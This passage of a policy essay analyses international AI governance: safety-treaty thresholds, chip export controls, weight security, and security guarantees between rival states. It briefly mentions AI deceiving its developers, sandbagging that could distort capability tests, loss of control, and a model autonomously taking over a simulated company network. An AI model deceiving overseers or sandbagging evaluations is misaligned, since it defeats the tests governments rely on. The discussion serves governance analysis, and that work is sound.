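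The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, takes a gentler approach. It checks whether a country's rules work in practice as well as on paper. A country on its "grey list" has promised to fix weaknesses by agreed dates. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) does not call for other states to apply stricter checks to those countries, and FATF's standards do not provide for cutting off whole classes of customers. A similar list for AI would give countries time to improve and would be more credible than a threat to end most trade over a single defect.

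*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) places these audits of governments between self-reporting, as under the Paris Agreement, and inspections of data centres. The audits intrude less than inspections but also reveal less about what companies are doing.

The aviation comparison doesn't hold for border checks. Officials can see a banned airline's plane when it lands, but they can't tell by looking at a car whether an engineer designed its brakes with an uncertified AI model. Importers would need records of every AI system used along the supply chain, much as sellers of certified timber must trace wood back to the forest. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods. Refusing to export chips would be easier to enforce, at least against countries that can't make their own.

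The United States and China would also be much harder to exclude than a small country, because both have large home markets and other countries would lose a great deal by refusing to trade with them. The threat of exclusion therefore works best on the countries least likely to build the most dangerous systems. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that under the strong version, the departure of a key state could set off a cascade that weakens or ends the scheme.

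### What states have agreed so far

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has produced the first legally binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Those states, the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, negotiated it over two years, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

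The convention covers public authorities and companies that act for them, as Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* explains. States must also address the risks from other companies, either by applying the convention's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option in a declaration recorded by the Dutch Treaty Database.

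Article 3 of the convention contains large exceptions. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. It does not cover national defence. It also mostly leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so it does little about a dangerous model that a company is still developing.

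The convention was also not yet in force in September 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The EU did so on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needed four more ratifications, including three from members. Albania's signature in June brought the number of signatories to 21, by the Council of Europe's count.

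According to Portfolio, the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". It is a binding treaty in form, but so far governments have mainly used it to express support for a principle. Signing still has some legal effect, because a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose before deciding whether to ratify.

The institutes that the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would rely on already work together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began in San Francisco in November 2024, and its members described themselves as technical organisations. In December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The new name omits "safety", as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) noted.

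The network has since met in Seoul and published guidance on good testing practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Shared methods would help countries trust each other's results. But the network studies how to test models and has no power to pause them.

China is also missing. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is the depositary of a separate agreement, signed in Shanghai in July 2026, that sets up a World AI Cooperation Organization meant to help countries share technology and coordinate their AI strategies. The agreement had 38 signatories by late November, including Russia, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем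 Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). A common standard for the leading developers would have to link these two groups or be negotiated outside both.

National rules are not converging quickly either. EU rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the twenty jurisdictions address much the same subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI, only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold, so a shared compute threshold would be new to most of them.

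### Do common standards stop companies cutting corners?

The main argument for common standards is that careful developers would no longer fall behind. If only one of two equally advanced companies runs a two-month safety test, it releases its model two months after its rival, but if both run the test, neither falls behind. The same applies to governments, which might otherwise weaken their rules to help their own companies.

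This removes the disadvantage of being careful, but a company that secretly skips the test still gains two months. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the chance of getting caught and the consequences. A standard without inspections or penalties would mostly bind companies that were already willing to comply.

Equal delays, like Amodei's slowdown, would leave China behind the United States. The leader can easily accept this, but the follower would lose a chance to catch up by taking risks. Trager and colleagues warn that in military competition, states behind the frontier may have the strongest incentives to cut corners. Common standards therefore help most between companies in the same market, and less between rivals who care about who is ahead.

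Companies would also keep competing on everything the standard leaves out. If the standard requires a test but doesn't specify how thorough it must be, they can all choose a shallow one. Regulators would have to keep raising the minimum as models improved.

Still, companies have reasons to want common rules. Those with strict regulators at home would like their foreign competitors to face the same costs, a motive that may have helped win American industry's support for the Montreal Protocol. A disaster at one company could also hurt all of them, just as Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged the nuclear industry in countries that had no accident. Trager and colleagues add, citing a study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, that treaties linked to trade have been more likely to achieve their aims. That is encouraging for their scheme, but the pattern may arise because governments attach trade rules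 to agreements they already intend to keep.

### When nobody knows what makes AI safe

A standard is only as good as the practices it requires. US nuclear regulators aim for less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets that target from the failure rates of its pumps, valves and other parts. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for an advanced AI model. Scholefield and colleagues note that the AI Security Institute has said tests can't currently certify that a system is safe.

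*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) describes two common ways for certification to fail. An organisation may earn a certificate without really changing its practices, or the scheme may miss its goal even when everyone follows it. Better audits can deal with the first problem. The second is more worrying here, because a company could follow every rule and still lose control of its system. A certificate might even do harm if it led governments to believe that a model was safe to use in a power grid or an army.

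One reply is that some precautions are worth taking anyway. Protecting a model from theft is useful whether or not the model is safe in its owner's hands, and reporting incidents helps everyone learn. Scholefield and colleagues therefore think that security and governance audits could start now. Cihon and colleagues recommend that certification emphasise lasting features of good governance, such as ethics training for developers, and adjust the technical criteria as AI changes. This is a good case for starting early, but ethics training and secure servers would not stop a system from deceiving its developers.

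Safety cases are a more ambitious approach. The regulator specifies how much risk is acceptable, and the developer has to present an argument showing that the system stays below that level. The argument doesn't have to follow a fixed checklist, so developers can use test results today and mathematical proofs later, if researchers find any.

That approach only works if the regulator is willing to refuse approval. If the institutes demand convincing evidence and nobody can supply it, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty becomes a halt at the compute threshold, but if they accept weak evidence, risky development continues with official approval. Whether the treaty works as a standard or a halt therefore depends heavily on how good safety science is when a model reaches the auditors, and governments could sign the same treaty while expecting opposite results.

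### Who writes the rules and who can afford them

Standards can also protect established companies. A few AI developers have much of the expertise needed to write them, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge, so these companies will influence the rules. They might recommend precautions that they already take but that would be expensive for a new competitor. A $1 million audit hardly matters to a company that spends billions on computing, but it could ruin a start-up.

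A high compute threshold addresses part of this objection. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the audit would cost less than the $1.4 million of computing in the table, and smaller projects would not need one. However, after three years of the algorithmic progress that MIRI assumes, the threshold would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. At the same rental price, a run of that size would cost about $50,000, and a $1 million audit would cost twenty times as much. Public funding for audits would help small developers but move the cost to taxpayers.

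The design of the standard-setting body also affects who will accept it. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives environmental, social and economic members equal voting power so that industry can't dominate. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI body modelled on the Forest Stewardship Council would have more legitimacy in poorer countries, while one modelled on the IAEA would be more acceptable to the leading AI powers, whose participation it needs. This is part of a wider trade-off between strict terms and broad membership.

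### Military exemptions

Trager and colleagues exclude AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. A model that a company develops for general sale is still covered, even if an army buys it. But a government could avoid the standard by moving its most ambitious project into the defence ministry, and stricter civilian rules would make this more tempting.

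They defend the exclusion by arguing that arms control is slow and that most advanced development is private. In 2022, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, while the US government invested about $3 billion. Armies also depend on civilian chips and software, so they would benefit from safer civilian products, and regulators could gain experience that later helps with military systems. This is a sensible argument for regulating civilian AI first, but it would be much weaker if a government took over a leading company or began a large project of its own.

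Scholefield and colleagues would ideally apply their treaty to military models as well. That would formally close the gap, but national institutes test the models. For the most secret systems, rivals would have to believe what a government's own institute told them about that government's weapons.

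## Keeping dangerous AI from more states and private groups

Unlike a red line, a non-proliferation agreement lets those who already have a dangerous capability keep it, and only stops it from reaching more states or private groups. A red line on autonomous cyberattacks would have obliged Anthropic to withdraw Claude Mythos Preview, which took over a simulated company network. Under a non-proliferation agreement, Anthropic could keep the model and let approved customers use it, as long as criminals and unapproved governments couldn't get it.

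An agreement to limit the spread of dangerous AI succeeds if the number of owners stops growing, or grows more slowly than it otherwise would. It does little about an owner who misuses the AI or loses control of it, although having fewer owners makes an accident less likely. Nobody knows the real risk, but if each owner independently had a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident each year, the chance of at least one accident that year would be about 3% with three owners and 18% with twenty.

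### Whom an agreement would keep out

Governments that talk about keeping AI from "bad actors" may mean terrorists and criminals, other states in general, or one particular rival. The United States and China agree most about terrorists and criminals. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, *US can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). Both countries have large financial systems to protect, and according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt markets and the global financial system.

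Governments can agree on this aim more easily than they can accept the restrictions it requires. The open-weight models that came closest to the frontier in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are both Chinese. To keep such models from criminals, the Chinese government would have to stop its own companies from publishing them once they became dangerous enough. The US government would have to do the same to American companies that release open weights.

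The two governments' interests overlap less on keeping dangerous AI from other states. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the NPT because neither wanted more nuclear powers. With AI, each leading power also wants customers. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in a speech at the Hudson Institute that his country must "ensure American-led systems are the global default". China wants to share technology through the World AI Cooperation Organization. These aims are compatible with non-proliferation if other countries only use finished systems and don't learn to build the most powerful ones. But each power would probably want exceptions for friendly countries.

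A rival can't share the aim of being kept behind. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not part of the talks when Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in September 2026. Washington does allow some chip sales to China. Reuters reported in May that Washington had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip, according to AsiaOne.

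### What can spread

| What spreads | How others get it | What an agreement could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Purchase, smuggling or remote rental | License exports, track chips and inspect data centres | Some chips still get through |
| Model weights | Theft or open release | Require strong security and restrict publication | Nobody can recall a copy |
| Methods and data | Publications, leaks and espionage | Require secrecy | Others can rediscover a method |
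| Trained people | New jobs and emigration | Forbid them to take files or reveal secrets | They keep their skills |

Chips are the easiest of these to control. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, points out that many steps in making them depend on only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The controls could also be narrow, since only about one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip. But foreign customers can use chips remotely without importing them. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*.

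Weights are a file, so their protection depends on the owner's security. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. At level 3, a company can probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. No AI company had reached that level when Belfield wrote, in September 2024. Security may have improved since then, but according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), companies are still unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. An agreement might therefore keep weights from ordinary criminals but not from the states with the best hackers.

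The same work proposes extending non-proliferation to algorithms and to data that improves AI, such as the simulated tasks that models learn from by trial and error. Its precedent is the "born secret" doctrine in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, under which information about nuclear weapon design is classified by default. The paper also observes that stolen AI secrets may lag behind the frontier, and that the state that stole them could guard them against further theft. Guarding them would limit how far the secrets spread, but only after another state had them.

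### An NPT and an IAEA for AI

Belfield's proposal rests mainly on chips. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would write safety and security standards ("safeguards"), monitor compliance, and promote access to AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would play the part of the NPT. Article III of the NPT restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to states that don't accept the IAEA's safeguards, and Belfield would apply a similar rule to AI chips:

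1. A country undertakes to regulate frontier AI according to the agency's safeguards and to track its advanced chips.
2. The agency checks compliance, at first from published documents, then by remote monitoring, and perhaps eventually by inspecting data centres.
3. Members sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that comply.
4. A country that doesn't comply can't buy them, but members can reconsider if it improves.

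Being denied new chips would hurt a country because chips become outdated within a few years or even months, so it couldn't stay at the frontier with a stockpile. The most important companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group of governments could run the scheme. Belfield thinks these governments would also want to prevent "compute havens", where companies could escape regulation as they escape taxes in tax havens.

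Members would first give each chip a unique number and record its transfers in a registry, which could start with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Random audits would then look for missing chips, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for them. Later chips could also help prove their location. A server near a chip's expected location would send it a cryptographic challenge and time the response. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip smuggled from Europe to China couldn't respond in time. Belfield puts the extra delay at a few microseconds, but light travels only 300 metres in a microsecond, so the real delay would be tens of milliseconds, which is much easier to detect.

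This plan would work better against other states than against terrorists. A terrorist group won't build a data centre with thousands of chips. It would steal or download a model, and could then run it on a small number of chips that the scheme deliberately exempts. The agreement would help against terrorists mainly by making each developer protect its models.

It would also probably leave out China. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the export controls and American fear of espionage. Without China, the proposal would lack the support of the rival superpower, which the NPT had.

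*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that controls exports of AI chips and of what other countries would need to make them. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onward to prevent smuggling. States that joined could get security benefits and access to computing for permitted uses, while reluctant states could face sanctions.

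These export controls resemble Belfield's, but they are meant to support a halt. Coalition members would also have to stop at the compute ceiling, so nobody could lawfully have a superintelligence to withhold from others. Belfield would let compliant members keep building more capable systems. A government that refused to join would lose its supply of chips under either scheme, but it would fall further behind the members only under Belfield's.

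### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All of them belong to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains that began in December 2025. According to The Standard, the initiative had 26 signatories by the time of the declaration.

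The text reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) calls protecting "sensitive technologies" and critical infrastructure a "shared endeavor". Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge used in AI supply chains, if their theft, illicit transfer or acquisition "by hostile actors" would bring a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or "undue economic leverage over the participants". The term also covers technologies whose unauthorised transfer or misuse could seriously endanger economic or national security. The signatories resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five, on subjects including supply chains and security.

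The US-led AI declaration is partly about non-proliferation. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* describes preventing leaks of sensitive knowledge as a central objective, and stopping such leaks makes it harder for others to build dangerous AI. But the declaration doesn't specify which capabilities are too dangerous to spread. It also doesn't restrict the open release of models, so a company in a signatory state could publish a model useful to terrorists without violating the declaration.

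Other parts of the declaration are about trade and competition. They criticize economic coercion and "non-market policies" and call for a "level playing field". In December 2025, Helberg, who convened the signing, had described the strategy behind Pax Silica as creating an edge "so insurmountable that no adversary or competitor can scale it", according to Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026). The State Department said at the launch that the initiative was not meant to isolate any one country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China's foreign ministry still objected to closed, exclusive groupings, and the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

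The conditions for lifting restrictions on China help show the motives behind them. Under Belfield's scheme, China could get the restrictions lifted by accepting safeguards and letting others verify them. The declaration offers no such route, which suggests that it is meant more to secure supplies and gain an advantage over China than to prevent proliferation.

It is also a weak barrier. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* describes it as a non-binding political understanding that allocates no money or production. Taiwan and the Netherlands, two of the five producers that Belfield considers essential, were not among the ten original signatories. Helberg expected the Netherlands to sign the following week, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Some signatories also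 remained open to working with China on AI. Within days, Australia agreed to hold talks with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister spoke of practical cooperation in healthcare and manufacturing AI.

### How long denial can work

Epoch AI, an AI research institute, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. The AI Security Institute found a similar gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. If those gaps persist, even a company that guards its weights perfectly can keep a capability from criminals for only about half a year, because another company will publish a model that is just as good.

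Both estimates describe a world without an agreement. If every government with a leading developer banned the open release of models above some level of danger, the gap would grow. One major exception would undo this, since anyone can download an open model from anywhere. An agreement among US allies that left out Chinese developers would therefore do little about open weights.

Training a model from scratch is much harder, so controls on chips could hold back small groups for longer. Belfield expected that a training run in 2030 could use up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times more than GPT-4. At the chip rental price used earlier for the proposed treaty thresholds, such a run would cost about $280 billion. If algorithms kept becoming three times more efficient each year, matching the 2030 model would cost about $1.1 billion after five years and $5 million after ten. Cheaper chips would shorten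 the wait. Even so, a terrorist group would probably have to wait most of a decade before it could afford to train such a model, but only a few months to get one if somebody published it.

Denying advanced AI to a large state delays it at best. After almost four years of American chip controls, the estimate Finke used in July 2026 put Chinese models only about seven months behind. The controls may still have worked, since China might well have been closer, or ahead, without them. But the small gap shows that a country with its own AI industry can stay near the frontier without free access to the best chips.

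Supporters can reply that even a short delay is useful because it gives defenders time to prepare. After Mythos exposed serious flaws in widely used software, the US Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to fix them, and planned to help regional and community banks next. If the AI Security Institute's estimate held, banks that began in May had three to six months before open-weight models matched the first Mythos version. That could be enough time to fix the worst flaws at large banks, but perhaps not at thousands of small ones.

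The value of a delay therefore depends on how long the defence takes to prepare. Engineers can fix a known software flaw in days. Preparing for an engineered pathogen may mean developing vaccines, stockpiling protective equipment and improving ventilation, which can take years, so a delay of four to seven months would help much less.

Denying access to AI models can also hinder defence. The US government briefly curbed foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in 2026, and Helberg said the purpose was to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). But foreign banks and hospitals use much of the same software as American ones. Unless they can use the models to find flaws in it, or someone tells them what the models found, they will be no better prepared when criminals get the same capability.

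### Haves and have-nots

The NPT recognises only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and all other members must forgo nuclear weapons. Belfield expects a similar complaint about AI, that the scheme unfairly divides countries into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many advanced chips but had no effective regulation of frontier AI when Belfield wrote, might especially resent losing access.

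Belfield's scheme is formally fairer than the NPT because any country that complies can qualify to train frontier models, but few could afford to. The agency would decide who complied, and if its members were all US allies, other countries would have little reason to trust its judgement. The leading AI developers would also concede less than the nuclear powers, which promised disarmament talks, because the developers could keep improving their systems while others waited.

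Even members of the group can feel like have-nots. Key4biz warns that European governments could end up coordinating restrictions for Washington without getting equivalent guarantees of technology or investment in return. Offering access to AI in exchange for restraint would answer part of this complaint, but it would not reassure a country that fears the owners will use their AI against it.

### The cost to open research

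With open weights, a university can study a model directly, adapt it to a local language and keep using it even if the developer changes its terms. A ban on publishing the most dangerous models would remove some of these benefits and make researchers more dependent on a few companies. It would also make those companies' safety claims harder to check independently, unless they gave outsiders access in some other way.

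How much an agreement would hinder legitimate research and use depends on what it controls. Limits on large chip purchases would barely affect most universities, which do not buy chips by the thousand. Restrictions on weights would affect more people, though a high danger threshold would exempt most models. Secrecy about methods would do the most damage, because scientists build on each other's published work. A "born secret" rule for AI could make it illegal for students to share ideas they had worked out alone, and it would not stop people abroad from having the same ideas. Such a rule is hard to justify unless the alternative is much worse, as it might be if a single discovery let small groups build something catastrophic.

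### The incentive to build independent supply chains

A country that can't buy advanced chips has a strong reason to smuggle them, manage with fewer, or make its own. Belfield acknowledges all three but replies that existing export controls already create these incentives. According to assessments available in 2024, smuggling was relatively small, and independent production was years if not decades away.

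The reply about smuggling looks weaker two years later. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that in November 2026 President Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of illegally transferring Nvidia chips to China, the third time that year he had authorised such action. We can't tell from the orders how many chips got through, but a government would be unlikely to issue three of them over a small amount of smuggling.

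China can withhold minerals in return. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of around 70%, according to International Energy Agency data cited by The Standard. In October 2025, Beijing announced tighter export controls on rare earths, then suspended them for a year after Trump met President Xi Jinping (Martin, 2025, *US to deepen minerals supply chain with 8 nations in AI race*). Pax Silica is partly an attempt to escape this dependence, so both sides are now building supply chains that the other can't cut off.

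Belfield's scheme to encourage safety with chips works only as long as countries need chips from its members. A rival that expects to be denied those chips whatever it does will try hardest to stop needing them. If China succeeds, the United States and its allies will no longer be able to offer chips in return for accepting safeguards.

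## Security guarantees between leading and lagging states

Even if every AI system were safe, a state that fell far behind in AI could lose its independence to the state that was ahead. A small lead may grow quickly, because AI systems help researchers build better ones and speed up other research, including research on weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes how the United States might use such a lead to develop new weapons, launch devastating cyberattacks or produce very skilful propaganda. At the extreme, it could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which means dominance in every area of power that it could maintain indefinitely.

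Nobody knows whether such an advantage is possible. The leader would have to be sure that a nuclear counterattack couldn't do it unacceptable harm, and that is very hard to achieve. But rivals may act simply because they fear the leader will gain this advantage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, warn that countries might take substantial action against AI development that could upset the balance of power. Patell and Guest think some governments might even risk nuclear war to prevent an existential threat to their sovereignty.

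Rivals may also distrust private companies. According to research that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A promise that covered only the US armed forces would probably not reassure Beijing.

### Two guarantees and an ordinary promise not to attack

Aarne and Petrie distinguish balance-of-power guarantees from sovereignty guarantees. The first limit shifts in relative power, while the second allow them but protect each state's independence, particularly its nuclear deterrent. If AI made the American economy five times as large as China's, but China's missiles could still deter an attack, the United States would have broken a balance-of-power guarantee but kept a sovereignty guarantee.

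Both guarantees limit how strong or how threatening a state may become, which goes further than the promise not to attack that UN members have already made in the UN Charter. A state with overwhelming strength could keep that promise and still dictate terms on trade or borders.

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a declining state may start a war "not because it fears being attacked" but because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but if Iraq had dominated the oil market, it would have had considerable power over the US economy, which relied on oil.

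Patell and Guest discuss a related idea, "restraint", in which a state may gain a decisive advantage but credibly commits not to use it to threaten another's survival. A balance-of-power guarantee would prevent the state from gaining the advantage. They concede that the difference is partly a matter of definition. A state that has very powerful AI but can prove it isn't turning that AI into strategic capabilities fits both descriptions.

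### Why a promise may not prevent a war

War destroys things both sides could have shared, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. Fearon gives two main reasons rational governments might still fight. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to lie about it, or they may face a commitment problem, in which one side can't trust the other to keep a deal later. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both to the period before superintelligence and treats commitment problems as the greater danger. Inspections can reveal private information, but they don't solve commitment problems, which can lead two states to fight even if they know everything about each other.

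Suppose two states compete for a prize worth 1 a year for ten years, and the winner of a conflict takes all of it. If the lagging state fights now, it has a 0.4 probability of winning and bears a cost of 0.5 either way, so fighting is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.5 = 3.5 to it.

If the lagging state waits, the leading state becomes strong enough to secure 0.9 a year by force from the second year on. The leading state might promise to take less, but it would have no reason to keep the promise. The most it can credibly offer is the whole prize this year and 0.1 a year afterwards, which is worth 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 to the lagging state. The lagging state fights because that is less than the 3.5 it would get from fighting.

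The table adds the leading state's results, assuming that a conflict would also cost it 0.5.

| Outcome | Lagging state | Leading state |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict now | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Peace without a guarantee | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| Sovereignty guarantee: 1 this year, then about 0.28 a year | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Balance-of-power guarantee: 0.4 every year | 4.0 | 6.0 |

A balance-of-power guarantee that holds the lagging state's share at 0.4 is worth 4.0 to that state, more than fighting. A sovereignty guarantee lets the share fall, but fighting is still the better choice unless the guarantee credibly secures the lagging state at least 2.5 over the nine later years, or about 0.28 a year.

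The leading state would most prefer peace without a guarantee, but the lagging state would then attack first. The leading state gets 5.5 from the conflict and at least 6.0 under either guarantee, so it gains by binding itself. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to limit its new strength or to transfer some of the sources of that strength to others. He interprets "compensation" in classical balance-of-power politics this way.

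Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition. Let *L* be what the leading state could secure by force now, *L′* what it could secure next year, *F* what the lagging state could secure by fighting now, and *T* the total value of the prize. Leaving out the discount that people usually put on future gains, fighting follows if

*L′* − *L* > *T* − (*L* + *F*).

The left side is the shift in power over one year. The right side is what a conflict would waste, which the two states could share by avoiding it. In the example, the shift is 8.1 − 5.5 = 2.6 and the waste is 10 − (5.5 + 3.5) = 1, so the states fight.

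The speed of the shift therefore matters as much as its size. A leading state that gained power slowly enough could keep the peace by making concessions each year. So an agreement could prevent a war by slowing the shift enough, without freezing the balance of power.

The example leaves out several things that could change the result:

- A conflict might cost far more than 0.5. If it cost the lagging state more than 2.1, waiting would be better even without a guarantee. A nuclear war would cost much more than that, but a government might hope that a limited attack on data centres would not lead to one.
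- The leading state might not give up the whole prize this year. If the lagging state got only its usual 0.4, it would need about 0.34 a year afterwards.
- AI could make the prize grow. If it tripled the yearly prize from the second year, and a conflict would destroy the chance of that growth, waiting would be worth 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, slightly more than fighting.
- The lagging state may be unsure what will happen. Suppose it keeps 0.4 a year unless the leader turns out to be both able and willing to overpower it, in which case it gets 0.1 from the second year. It then prefers to wait if it puts the chance of this below about 19%.

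The example also ignores other countries and the danger that both sides lose control of AI. Governments can't put a number on their survival as easily as on a share of a prize. The example is mainly useful for showing that war can break out even when nobody wants it or makes a mistake.

### Seven ways to preserve the balance of power

Aarne and Petrie list seven methods, which states could combine. Several would use the guarantee processors that they propose for AI chips.

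Caps on the inputs to AI development would limit the size of models or the data and compute used to train them. These caps are relatively easy to implement, and they stop a state from pulling ahead just by training larger models. But algorithms would keep improving, and AI can help improve them. If two states are limited to models of the same size but one has five times as many chips, that state can run five times as many copies of its best model for AI research, so its lead could still grow.

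A cap on the total computing power in a state's data centres would weaken this effect. Governments could enforce it with good tracking of the chip supply chain, without special chips. The main difficulty would be agreeing on the limits, since letting each state keep the computing power it has would preserve the leader's advantage, while an equal ceiling for all might require the leader to switch off chips while others catch up.

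Caps on measured capability would limit what AI systems can do, whichever algorithms they use. They would protect a lagging state better, but only if sandbagging couldn't distort the test results. Even with equally capable models, a state with more computing power could use them much more widely in its economy and armed forces.

An agreement could give other states access to the leader's models instead of holding the leader back. The leader could charge a market price. With suitable chips, the recipient could use a model in private without being able to copy its weights or remove its safeguards, and the leader couldn't take the model back. Chips could in principle block a new model from running until its owner had shared it, but this would probably require a trusted third party. Aarne and Petrie therefore think states would more likely enforce sharing by other means, so a leader might stop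 sharing when a new model mattered most. Delays would also matter more when sharing AI for security than for development. A hospital can benefit from a year-old model, but an army that gets it a year late may already be at a serious disadvantage.

States could also give each other a veto. In the simplest version, each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing to renew a licence that the chips need. Lagging states would not use this power regularly, but it would help them persuade the leader to slow down or share technology, much as a threat of sabotage might, but with less risk of violence. However, a state could also use its veto in an unrelated dispute and shut down computers that foreign banks and hospitals rely on. A veto limited to new kinds of training runs, or to much wider use of existing models, would do less damage but be harder to implement.

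A joint international project could carry out all frontier development, so that no member got ahead of the others. Aarne and Petrie say this would demand a lot politically, although it might grow out of arrangements for sharing or vetoes. Members would also need evidence that nobody was running a secret project. A joint project would give members equal access only to the technology, so those with stronger industries could still use its results to make more weapons.

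Finally, states could limit their armed forces to roughly their present size, for example by promising not to build huge fleets of drones. Inspectors can count drones more easily than they can measure algorithms. But a state might quickly convert civilian drones to military use. It could also gain an advantage without new equipment, through cyberattacks, better strategy or persuasion. And if its economy and technology advanced far beyond those of its rivals, having equal numbers of weapons would do little to protect the rivals.

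Combining caps on inputs with caps on total computing looks the most practical, because both limit things inspectors can measure. On Powell's condition, slowing the shift in the balance of power could be enough, even if the caps didn't stop it entirely. None of the seven methods would prevent shifts in power that have nothing to do with AI.

### Two kinds of sovereignty guarantee

A state could promise not to develop technology, such as highly advanced missile defence, that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents. The ABM Treaty once limited missile defences. This guarantee would protect nuclear-armed states and the allies under their protection, but it would not benefit countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector.

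A state could instead promise not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons that threaten others. This would protect countries without nuclear weapons and make nuclear powers more secure. It is a form of arms control, which often fails because inspections that prove compliance also reveal military secrets. Aarne and Petrie suggest that special chips could prove how a weapon is configured without revealing much else. An AI-controlled drone could perhaps learn to tell attack from defence and refuse to attack, though they call this one of their most speculative ideas.

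Governments would also have to agree on what counts as defence. If a state destroys missiles on its rival's territory just before the rival launches them, it will probably call this defence, while the rival will call it a first strike, so drones trained on one government's definition would not reassure the other.

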